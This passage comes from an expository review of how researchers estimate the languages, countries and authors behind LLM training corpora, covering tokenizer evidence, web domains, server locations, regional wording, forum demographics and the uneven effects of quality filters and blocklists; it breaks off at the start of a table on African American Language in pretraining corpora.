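Since 2024, researchers have moved from studying whole languages to studying individual tokens. A token's number in the vocabulary shows roughly how early it was added, and tokens added earlier tend to be more frequent. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) used this relationship to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data was polluted, based on tokens that experts had labelled as pollution.

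Zhang, Ren and colleagues extended the idea to any token in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026). They found that the relationship between a token's number and its frequency has a similar shape across languages and kinds of text. So they measured this relationship on public corpora, used it to estimate each token's frequency in the hidden text, and added up the results by language. When a token occurred in several languages, they divided its frequency among those languages.

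In a test with equal amounts of English, French, Chinese and Japanese, the new method's estimates were off by about 3% of each language's share on average. The 2024 method's estimates were off by about 9%, overestimating English and French and underestimating Chinese and Japanese. This bias may help explain why the 2024 method estimated that Chinese made up only 0.8% of the text used to train the GPT-4o tokenizer, no more than Georgian.

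An equal mix of four languages is an easy test because a real mix may have dozens of languages with less than 1% each. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on the tokenizer of SmolLM, a model with public training data. The average error was about 6%, but the three categories were datasets, not languages. They could not check the method on ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, whose training data are secret.

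Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, ask whether a tokenizer's training text included one particular dataset. Common strings become tokens with or without the dataset, so they are weak evidence. A string that is frequent in the dataset but rare elsewhere is much better evidence, because it might not have become a token otherwise. A researcher could use such strings to test whether a developer's tokenizer was trained on a certain archive of Tamil news, for example. But a positive result would not show how much Tamil there was in total, or that the model itself was trained on the archive.

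### What an outsider can say about a closed model

A model's skill in a language is an unreliable guide to how much of its training data is in that language. Takase and Honda suggest that if a model solves mathematics problems best when it reasons in English, English probably makes up much of its training data. But in their own results, two models did best in other languages, although sampled output from their model families was mostly English. The tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters averaged 78.1% when it reasoned in Chinese and 74.8% in English, while the sampled output of a smaller model in the same family was 77.7% English. A tuned LLM-jp model averaged 49.2% in Japanese and 43.7% in English. Fluent answers in Amharic show that a model has learned from some Amharic, but not how much.

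If a closed model's tokenizer is public, an outsider can use it to estimate which languages the developer wanted to process efficiently. The estimate should name the tokenizer, the year and the unit. According to a 2024 estimate, languages other than English made up about 39% of the bytes used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. It would be wrong to report this figure as their share of the model's training data. Some tokenizers are not public. Anthropic, for example, released the tokenizer for its first two Claude models but not the one for Claude 3.

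A closed model probably also learned from a larger share of English than the crawl contains, because all six models in the sampling study apparently did. This is an inference from other developers' choices, and BLOOM's developers chose differently, with about 30% English. Researchers can know the exact percentage for a closed model only if its developer discloses it. Without that disclosure, researchers who publish an estimate should first test their method on a similar model with a known mix and report the error in percentage points for each language.

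## Assigning text to countries and regions

A language label doesn't show which country a text comes from, and few pages state their origin in machine-readable form. Researchers therefore infer the country from the web address, the server's location, the places named in the text, or wording typical of one region.

These clues can disagree even for a single page. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) describes an Egyptian recipe in Arabic whose page is hosted on a French server and declares its locale as Egypt in its code. The page's .com address doesn't indicate any country, and the recipe's author could live in a third country, such as Kuwait.

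### Web addresses

The ending of a web address is its top-level domain. Some belong to a country, such as .de for Germany or .br for Brazil, but anyone in the world can register a .com or .net address. Common Crawl uses the country domains to sort its pages by continent. The table gives each group's percentage of all pages in that year's crawls.

| Domains | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
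| .com and .net | 76.47 | 50.19 | 50.02 | 44.95 |
| Europe | 4.69 | 27.99 | 28.21 | 29.70 |
| Asia | 0.81 | 6.62 | 6.36 | 8.89 |
| South America | 0.51 | 2.04 | 1.66 | 2.97 |
| North America | 0.84 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Oceania | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Africa | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| .org, .edu, .gov, .mil and all others | 15.64 | 9.68 | 10.83 | 9.82 |

North America's 1.59% share is about half of South America's, which can't be an accurate measure of who publishes on the web. American sites mostly use .com, .org or .edu instead of .us, so the table doesn't assign most of them to a continent.

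The same problem affects Africa. It has about 1.5 billion people, or 19% of the world's population, but African domains have only 0.61% of the pages. Its share of pages is therefore about 0.03 times its share of population. This ratio treats every African page on a .com address as coming from elsewhere. Leaving out pages not assigned to a continent raises Africa's share to 1.3% and the ratio to 0.07, but this assumes that African publishers choose .com as often as everyone else.

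The table still shows that Africa's share of pages is far below its 19% share of the world's population. For the two shares to match, African publishers would have to own about 41% of the .com and .net pages, which isn't credible. But the domains can't show whether the gap is a factor of ten or thirty. Some of the gap also arises because the crawler favors well-linked sites, which, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), makes the sites of digitally marginalized communities less likely to be included.

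Assigning all .com pages to the United States would put many of them in the wrong country. According to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* (2026), 67.5% of .com sites were in English in June 2026, so about a third were in other languages. Many of the English-language sites must also belong to companies in India, Nigeria or Germany.

### How crawling choices move the shares

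Europe's share of pages fell from 22.76% in 2012 to 5.97% in 2013, then rose from 4.69% in 2015 to 27.99% in 2019. Europeans' actual share of the web can't have grown sixfold in four years. The share of pages from the Russian domain .ru rose even faster, from 0.11% in 2015 to 6.06% in 2018.

Common Crawl attributes changes in the size of its crawls to the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems. A change in the starting addresses is probably also the main reason for the European jump. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of .edu pages fell by almost three quarters and that of .gov and .mil pages by more than four fifths, as one would expect if the crawler had previously started from a list dominated by well-known American sites.

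The cause of a later dip is certain:

| Domain | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .uk | 2.38% | 1.75% | 0.77% | 2.09% |
| .br | 1.40% | 1.05% | 0.49% | 1.41% |
| .au | 1.05% | 0.80% | 0.41% | 1.05% |

The British domain lost two thirds of its share of Common Crawl by 2023 and had regained most of it a year later. From September 2022 to October 2023, Common Crawl used a wrong setting that excluded some domain endings. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* lists these endings, which include co.uk, org.uk, com.br, com.au and co.za. Most British, Brazilian and Australian companies use one of them.

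Europe's total hardly changed, at 29.17% in 2021 and 28.21% in 2023, so a continent's share can stay nearly the same even when a large part of one country's data is missing. The error also affects corpora built from only a few crawls. An English corpus made from the crawls of early 2023 would contain almost nothing from co.uk sites, and its language statistics would not show the gap. Corpora that pool many years of crawls, such as FineWeb2, are less affected.

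### Finer clues in the address

Besides its ending, a web address may include a folder that indicates a country, such as "/en-in/" for Indian readers, and other pages on the same site may declare a country in their code. Al Ghussin and colleagues used such clues to label all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They first built a lookup table with 1.3 million entries from evidence about individual sites in a sample of Common Crawl records. For each document, their program looks for an explicit locale in the address, then for the site in the table, then for other hints in the address, and finally for a country domain.

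Even this method found a region for only 25.61% of the documents. About five sixths of the collection is English text from FineWeb, much of it presumably on .com sites with no regional clue. The largest labeled group is British English, with 1.33 billion documents, or about 17% of those located. It is larger than American English, probably because so many British sites use .uk, which makes them easier to recognize.

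To check the labels, Al Ghussin and colleagues drew 1,000 addresses at each level of confidence and compared each label with the server's country and with the locale that the page declares. High-confidence labels matched the declared locale 41.4% of the time and the server's country 21.9% of the time. For low-confidence labels, the figures were 9.6% and 17.1%. Similar locale declarations went into the lookup table, so the check against declared locales isn't fully independent. This overlap should raise the match rate, which makes 41.4% look rather low. However, a mismatched label isn't necessarily wrong, since a site's server, audience and owner can all be in different countries. Al Ghussin and colleagues treat the labels as weak evidence about pages and advise against using them to locate authors.

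The labels still reveal differences that a language label misses. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted the topics of each group's documents into 14 cultural categories and compared the profiles. On their distance measure, where 0 means identical profiles, Arabic text from Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079, and English text from India and the United States by 0.071. Random halves of a single group differed by less than 0.002 in 95% of cases, so the gaps between countries are much larger than chance would produce. But about a third of the groups draw more than half their documents from one site, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between websites rather than countries. The categories are also rough, since they were assigned automatically and matched the choice of human annotators for only about a fifth of the topics.

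If a publisher's home country is known, its text can be assigned to that country even when its web address ends in .com. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched the web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2 against a list of state media outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. This method covers only the publishers on the list. It also identifies the publisher's country, which may not be the readers' country, because state media often write in foreign languages for audiences abroad.

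### Server locations

Every website is on a server with a numerical IP address, and commercial databases assign these addresses to countries, so even .com sites can be assigned a country. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive, and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States.

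They also compared the US count with the counts for the four countries they list as having the next-largest English-speaking populations. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. Since the US share of C4 is 51.3%, these countries' shares are about 1.7% for India, 0.05% for the Philippines, 0.03% for Pakistan and 0.015% for Nigeria. Nigeria's share is about 27 pages in the sample.

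The result is still the best-known figure on where English training text comes from, but it describes a single crawl from 2019. It also assigns pages to countries by the location of their servers, so a newspaper in Lagos that rents space in a data centre in Virginia counts as American. Dodge and colleagues warn that many sites are not hosted locally. Some companies keep copies of a site in several countries so that readers can load it from a nearby server, and the country a lookup returns then depends partly on where the researcher is. These practices probably affect the counts for poorer countries most, because those countries have fewer data centres.

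### Georeferenced corpora

A georeferenced corpus attaches a place to every text, so that linguists can compare how people use a language in different countries. The largest example from the web is the Corpus of Global Language Use, which Dunn built from 147 billion Common Crawl pages collected between March 2014 and June 2019 (*Mapping Languages*). Removing duplicates, menus and error messages left 423 billion words. The corpus has at least a million words for each of 148 languages and 158 countries.

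Dunn located the text by country domain. He left out .com and some country domains that people around the world use for other purposes, such as .tv (Tuvalu) and .ai (Anguilla). The method assigns text to the site's country, regardless of where the writer was born. This is an advantage for minority languages, because the corpus includes 18 million words of Turkish from German sites and 11 million words of Arabic from French ones, which a count by language alone would mix with text from Turkey and the Arab countries.

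Western Europe has 5.7% of the world's people but supplies 33.6% of the words. The three African regions together supply 1.7%. Dunn tested how well several factors predict the number of words per country. Population alone had a correlation of 0.43 with the word count, and adjusting population for internet access and income per person raised the correlation to 0.57. That still accounts for only about a third of the variation between countries. Differences in the domains each country's publishers prefer and the way the crawler chose its pages could account for much of the rest.

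Regional shares in a georeferenced corpus depend on how the corpus was processed as well as on what is on the web. An earlier version of Dunn's corpus, with 16.6 billion words, drew on the same archive, but the correlation between the two versions in words per country is only 0.29. The newer version includes domains in non-Latin scripts, handles Chinese and Japanese better, and has a higher limit on the number of pages from any one country. Western Europe's share rose from 14.5% in the earlier version to 33.6% in the newer one.

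For comparison, Dunn collected 8 billion words of tweets from within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities. The location comes from the tweet, so it is much closer to where the writer was. African regions supply 11.6% of these words, nearly seven times their share of the web corpus. Twitter users aren't representative of any population, but the contrast suggests that many Africans who write online publish little on African web domains.

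*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) tests language models on georeferenced English tweets. It groups the tweets into about 86,000 small collections, each with one tweet per word on a fixed list, so that differences in topic don't distort comparisons between places. About 64% of the collections come from outside North America and Western Europe. Researchers can use such collections to measure how well a model predicts the English of different places, but not to determine where the pages in a training corpus came from.

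### Places named in the text

Many websites have an "about" page on which the owner mentions a town or country. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected such pages from 10.3 million English-language websites in 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. A program found the place names and used context to decide which place each one meant, so that "Alexandria, Virginia" counted for the United States, not Egypt. Each website was then assigned to the country its page mentioned most often.

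Lucy and colleagues labeled each website with the country mentioned most often. This located 63.2% of the websites, while country domains would have located only 10.38%. They read 200 pages to test the labels, and about 79% of the labeled websites were from or based in the country assigned. Using the first country mentioned would have been right for only 65%. Travel blogs and exporters cause many of the errors, because they name places they visit or ship to.

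The United States leads with 3.0 million websites, followed by the United Kingdom with 803,000, India with 335,000, Canada with 306,000 and Australia with 269,000. Nigeria has 30,000. India has about 11% as many English websites as the United States by place names, but only 3.4% as many pages by server location in C4. For Nigeria the figures are 1% and 0.03%, a difference of more than thirtyfold. One method counts websites and the other pages, and the crawls are from different years, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The server method probably missed most of the Nigerian text in C4.

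Each region's share of the text depends heavily on the evidence used to locate it. The table gives each region's percentage of the text that each method could locate, so the first two rows leave out .com pages. Lucy and colleagues studied only English websites, while the other rows cover all languages.

| Evidence | Unit | North America | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's country domains, 2026 | Pages | 4% | 66% | 1.3% |
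| Dunn's web corpus | Words | 12% | 53% | 1.7% |
| Dunn's tweets | Words | 6% | 32% | 12% |
| Place names on "about" pages | English websites | 51% | 23% | 3.4% |

The last row also allows a rough estimate of how much .com and .net pages might add to Africa's share of Common Crawl. If 3.4% of these pages were African, the share would rise from 0.61% to about 2.1%, or from about a thirtieth to about a ninth of Africa's share of the world's population. The estimate is uncertain because it applies a figure for English websites to pages in every language, but it shows that Africa's share depends heavily on pages with no country domain.

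Place names also let researchers test how filtering changes the regional mix. When Lucy and colleagues removed the pages with the lowest English scores from the language identifier CLD2, websites from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to lose their page as websites from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained two languages. Others were in English but had many names of people, products and places that the identifier did not recognize as English. A developer who keeps only pages with high English scores therefore loses more of the English that people write in Asia.

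This approach depends on pages in which people describe themselves. Counting country names across a whole corpus instead measures what the text is about. A guidebook to Kenya mentions Kenya hundreds of times even if its publisher is in London. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which counts mentions of countries in the captions of image collections, states this limit and treats its counts as references to a country, not as evidence of origin.

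Simple counts of place names can also be wrong because many places share their name with something else. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) found 15 million country names in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, an English corpus. It didn't count towns, because a search for the Swiss town of Fully also finds the English word "fully". The same problem affects some countries, such as Georgia, Jordan and Chad.

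### American and British wording

Of the four kinds of evidence, only regional wording doesn't need an address or a place name. Nayeem and Rafiei used it to measure how far corpora lean towards American English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 in vocabulary, such as "flashlight" and "torch". For each pair, they divided the count of the American form in a corpus by the combined count of both forms.

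Word pairs miss differences in grammar and phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". For these, Nayeem and Rafiei developed a score called DiAlign. It breaks a text into all sequences of two to five words and drops those that contain names or consist only of very common words. It then looks up how frequent each remaining sequence is in American and in British books, using Google's collection of books from 1950 to 2022. If *a* is the American frequency and *b* the British one, the sequence gets the value

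log₂(*a* / *b*)

The value is positive for American phrases, negative for British ones and zero for phrases that are equally common in both. The program multiplies it by a weight of |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), so that phrases with similar frequencies count for little, and by a further 1.5 if the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs. It adds up the American values and the British values separately, ignoring the minus signs. The American alignment of the text is

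American total / (American total + British total)

Suppose a short text has only two usable phrases. The first is four times as common in American books, so its value is 2, its weight is 3/5 and it adds 1.2 to the American total. The second is twice as common in British books and contains "colour". Its value is −1 and its weight is 1/3. With the factor of 1.5, it adds 0.5 to the British total. The American alignment is 1.2 / 1.7, or 71%, so the program classifies the text as American.

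Nayeem and Rafiei tested the score on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It correctly classified 93.18% of them as American or British English. This is a good result for passages of about 30 words, but the setting was easy because both outlets employ professional writers and editors, and every passage belonged to one of the two varieties. The test also can't fully separate British English from BBC style. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they labeled the passages by publisher and that no one judged them individually.

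The last column gives the percentage of documents that DiAlign classified as American in a sample of 10,000 from each of six corpora.

| Corpus | American spelling | American vocabulary | American by DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
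| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

American forms are more common than British forms in every corpus and on every measure. The three measures overlap, but their agreement makes it unlikely that a few odd words produced the result. Nayeem and Rafiei's conclusion that American English is overrepresented is less clear, because their statistical test compares the counts with an equal split between American and British forms, which there is no obvious reason to expect. The United States has about 340 million people and the United Kingdom about 70 million, so Americans make up 83% of the combined population. In the website counts by Lucy and colleagues, the United States has 79% of the two countries' total. By either standard, the 72% to 80% share of American forms is about what one would expect, or slightly less.

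A broader baseline changes the conclusion again. Writers in India, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia and Nigeria mostly follow British spelling. Counting their websites with British ones lowers the American share of the total to 64%, and by this measure the corpora do lean towards American English. The comparison still leaves out Canada, where writers mix the two conventions, and countries such as China and Germany, where people learn either form as a foreign language.

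Some of the pairs are also poor evidence of where a writer comes from. Endings in -ize and -ise account for 11.6% of the list, and the study counts -ize as American, but Oxford University Press and many British academics write "organize" and "realize". British programmers also write "program" for software, which the list counts as American because the British form is "programme". American text can also be mistaken for British, since "lift" is the British word for an elevator but Americans use it as a verb. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" there usually meant an online post. These errors probably don't reverse the overall result, since most types of spelling difference favor the same variety, but they make the exact percentages uncertain. Recounting without the -ize pairs would show how much they contribute.

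The test measures only American and British alignment, and the two always add up to 100%. A Nigerian or Indian newspaper that writes "colour" and "programme" will probably count as British. Phrases that distinguish Indian or Nigerian English from British English affect the score only if their use also differs between American and British books. The British quarter of a corpus may therefore include a good deal of text from Asia and Africa, and the score can't show how much.

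Nayeem and Rafiei suggest extending the method to other varieties by building a reference collection for each one. For Indian English, this could consist of text from Indian newspapers and institutions, identified partly by the domain .in, so the wording test would still depend on web addresses. If the collection were mostly edited news from .in sites, the score would work best for that kind of Indian English and could miss the English of Indian bloggers on .com sites.

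Even a perfect score would measure only wording, so an alignment of 74% doesn't mean that Americans wrote 74% of the text. A Brazilian engineer may have learned American English at school, a British novelist's American publisher may change the spelling, and a spelling checker left on American English will correct "colour" to "color".

Text written by language models further weakens the link. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions in English, DiAlign classified between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American. When they asked for British English, it still classified between 30% and 70% as American. A company in Nairobi that has a chatbot write its website will often publish American English, which a later crawl will collect.

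## Finding out who wrote the English text

Spelling and web addresses give clues about which country a text comes from, but they reveal almost nothing else about its author. Few pages state the writer's age, sex or education in a form that a program can read. Researchers therefore use surveys of the people who use large sites, or pages where site owners describe themselves. They also look for dialects spoken or written mainly by one social group.

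### Forum users as writers and as selectors

Users of Reddit, a large American discussion site, influence training corpora through their posts and their votes. In an early version of Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, Reddit posts made up about 3% of the tokens and 9% of the documents. Developers also use the votes to choose which pages to collect from other sites. For GPT-2, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against it.

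Reddit's votes have probably had more influence than its posts. According to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, WebText2, the successor to WebText, supplied 22% of GPT-3's training mix. OpenAI also used pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text when it trained the quality filter for the web crawl, so the votes indirectly affected much of the remaining text.

The Reddit users who voted for these pages mostly didn't write them. OpenAI never released WebText, but Gururangan, Card and colleagues analyzed a public replica, OpenWebText, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, with 1.5% of the documents each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. Professional journalists therefore wrote much of the text that Reddit users selected. In 2018, members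 of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff.

### Who uses Reddit

The best recent figures on Reddit's users come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026. A quarter said yes when asked if they ever used Reddit.

| Characteristic | Share of each group that uses Reddit |
|---|---|
| Sex | Men 27%, women 23% |
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
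| Education | High school or less 12%, some college 27%, college graduates 36% |
| Income | Under $30,000: 16%; $100,000 or more: 36% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian 43%, Black 26%, White 25%, Hispanic 19% |
| Place | Suburban 29%, urban 27%, rural 16% |

These percentages don't show what share of Reddit's users are men. Men make up about 49% of US adults, so their share of the site's adult American users is

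(0.49 × 27) / (0.49 × 27 + 0.51 × 23) = 53%

By the same method, about a third of the users are under 30, given that this age group is about a fifth of the adult population.

Older figures show a much younger and more male user base. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an influential critique of large language models, cited a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Gururangan and colleagues give 71% and 59% for the same year, which may refer only to people who got news on the site. Pew has changed its survey methods since then, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Reddit use now varies far more by education than by sex, and college graduates are three times as likely to use the site as people who did not go beyond high school.

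Survey estimates of how many US adults use Reddit differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) put the share at 26%, while Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put it at 45% in the same year. Verasight recruits some respondents online, so its sample may include more people who spend a lot of time on the internet. Both surveys exclude Reddit users outside the United States.

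### Who edits Wikipedia

Men make up a much larger share of Wikipedia's editors than of Reddit's users. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites the latest contributor survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site. In that survey, 80% of respondents identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and 4% preferred not to answer. Respondents could choose more than one category.

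Bender and colleagues cited surveys in which women made up 8.8% to 15% of contributors, so the latest figure is near the top of the earlier range. Any trend is hard to separate from differences in who answers the surveys. *Wikipedians/Demographics*, Wikipedia's own page on its editors, reports that men made up 91% of respondents to a worldwide survey in 2011. It also cites a study that estimated that 84% of English Wikipedia's editors in 2008 were men, after correcting for sex differences in who completes such surveys. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's contributors, found a more even gender balance in a survey that covered readers as well as contributors.

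The figures by country are much older. In 2011, 20% of Wikipedia editors across all language editions lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America. These figures are too old to describe current editors, but training corpora presumably still include some of the articles those earlier editors wrote.

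### Why a survey of users doesn't give the authorship of text

Most people who use a site write little or nothing on it. According to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (2026), 26% of US adults had publicly posted, shared or commented on news in the week before the survey, while 56% had chatted about it or shared it privately. These figures cover all websites and apps, not just Reddit.

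To calculate how much of a forum's text a group wrote, a researcher would need five numbers for each group: the number of users *N*, the share who post *p*, the average number of posts per poster *m*, the average length of a post *w*, and the share of the words that the corpus's filters keep *k*. The group's share of the text is then

*N p m w k* / (the sum of *N p m w k* over all groups)

A user survey gives only *N*, and small differences in the other factors can combine into a large one. Suppose a forum has 500 male and 500 female users, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women post in a given month. Five of the men and one of the women write 200 posts each, and the other posters write five each. The men then write 1,225 posts and the women 320. Men are 50% of the users and 67% of the posters, but they write 79% of the posts. If all posts are the same length, the six most frequent posters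 write 78% of the text.

Editing on Wikipedia is similarly concentrated. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that more than 600,000 people with accounts had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, 45% of them on the English edition. More than 15 million accounts have edited the English edition. In a typical month, a little over 5,000 of its editors, about 2% of those active, make at least 100 edits each. A survey that gives every editor the same weight is therefore a poor guide to who wrote most of the articles.

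Edit counts can also mislead, because approved bots made nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits in 2024. Many of these edits only fix links or undo vandalism, but some bots write whole articles. Lsjbot helped make the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, the second largest by number of articles, although that edition has few active human users.

### Websites whose owners describe themselves

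The "about" pages that Lucy and colleagues collected are better evidence, because site owners write them about themselves. The dataset, AboutMe, pairs each "about" page with a random page from the same website. Lucy and colleagues used the first page to find out who ran the site and the second to test how filtering affects the site's text. They inferred the owner's country and three other characteristics.

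To identify topics, they counted the words on each about page, gave more weight to words that few other pages used, and grouped the pages into 50 clusters. Each cluster takes its name from its typical words, such as "law, legal" or "fashion, women".

To separate individuals from organizations, they first checked whether the web address contained "about-me" or "bio", which indicated an individual, or "about-us", which indicated an organization. For addresses that contained only "about", they trained a classifier on features such as pronouns and personal names. The classifier had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100. About three quarters of the sites (7.7 million) belonged to organizations, and the other 2.6 million belonged to individuals.

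To identify social roles, they labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model on them to extract the words people use to identify themselves. From "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", the model should extract all three roles. It had an F1 of about 90 and found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages. The largest group of occupations was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites. Computing and mathematics had 365,000, and teaching and library work had 308,000. Artists and photographers are probably so numerous because a website brings them clients, while most cleaners or bus drivers have no professional reason to run one.

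Lucy and colleagues did not infer race or sex, because people seldom state them on these pages and guesses would often be wrong. AboutMe therefore can't show how much English web text women or Black Americans wrote, though it is the broadest evidence on the occupations and interests of the people behind that text. It also counts each website once, whether the site has ten pages or ten thousand.

### Whose pages ten filters remove

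Lucy and colleagues tested six quality filters and four language identifiers. Four of the quality filters are classifiers that score how closely a page resembles a reference collection. The fifth measures how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page's text. The sixth is a set of 19 rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words, taken from Gopher, a Google DeepMind model.

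For the five filters that give a score, they simulated two policies. One kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If the filters had treated all occupations alike, every percentage in the table below would be about 10%.

| Standard of quality | Role most often kept by the strict policy | Role most often removed by the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
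| Like Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Like Reddit-linked pages | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Like pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Like Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Predictable from Wikipedia | Law clerks, 30% | Jewelry designers, 17% |

The choice of reference text affects whose pages a filter keeps. The filter based on Reddit-linked pages gave high scores to the sites of game designers, data scientists and software engineers, and low scores to those of estate agents. The Wikipedia classifier removed the pages of people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" about twice as often as average. These filters measure how well a page's subject fits the reference collection at least as much as how well the page is written.

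The Gopher rules also had uneven effects, though they don't use a reference collection. They removed 47% of the pages in the "fashion, women" cluster and 19% in "law, legal". They also removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Lucy and colleagues read samples from heavily filtered clusters and found pages that listed product names and had probably consisted mostly of pictures. Such pages may be useful to shoppers but have little text for a language model to learn from.

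The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organizations to do better because they can afford editors. The pattern held for nearly every filter, even among pages on the same topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations had lower quality scores, but the relationship was small. A country's gross domestic product was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

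Geography mattered most for the language identifiers. Pages from Asia had the lowest scores of any continent with all four identifiers, even when Lucy and colleagues used regressions to account for topic, page length and type of owner. They accounted for topic because it could have explained why CLD2 removed so many pages from Eastern Asia, where 29.2% of websites were in a low-scoring cluster about product quality and equipment. Regions with more paragraphs in languages other than English tended to have lower English scores, with an average correlation of −0.79.

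The true loss is probably larger. AboutMe includes only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English, so English pages from Asia that scored lower are missing from the comparison. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row, and a group that loses slightly more pages at every step can end up with a much smaller share.

### School newspapers and local wealth

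Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a quality filter gives higher scores to text from richer places. They collected 910,000 articles that the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019, and matched each school to census data on its area. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar subjects everywhere and their writers live near the school.

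OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier gave each article a probability of being "high quality", and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each school.

Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher scores. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one percentage point in a school's average score went with any one of the following:

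- home values twice as high
- four times as many students
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- 14 percentage points more people living in urban areas

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school has four times as many students as another and is in an area where homes cost four times as much, the share of adults with degrees is 34 percentage points higher, and the share of people living in urban areas is 70 percentage points higher. According to the regression, the first school's average score would be about 10 points higher.

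Even so, the regression accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's topic had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5.

The study shows a bias in scores and doesn't measure how much text each group lost. OpenAI used the scores to sample pages, so a one-point difference in score doesn't mean that one more page in a hundred was kept. All the newspapers used the same website template, and Gururangan and colleagues note that the poorest schools may have no online paper. Their findings may not apply to social media or to adults' writing.

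### Words that exclude a page

The English corpus C4 also used a much simpler filter. Its developers discarded every document that contained any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", whatever the word meant in context. Dodge and colleagues found that this blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities.

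By their count, C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the blocklist, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The blocklist therefore removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Long documents are more likely to contain at least one listed word, so the blocklist can remove a whole novel or long forum thread because of one sentence.

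In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), a classifier labeled 447,032 documents in the version of C4 without the blocklist as African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. It labeled 280,604 in the version with the blocklist, so the blocklist had removed 37% of these documents, nearly five times the rate for all documents.

The blocklist also changed the kind of African American Language in the corpus. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the blocklist but far less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that such changes could affect speakers differently depending on their region and class.

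### African American Language in pretraining corpora

Deas and colleagues applied the same classifier to 12 English-centered corpora. The table covers some of these corpora and shows the share of documents in each whose most likely label was African American Language.

| Corpus | Share of documents |
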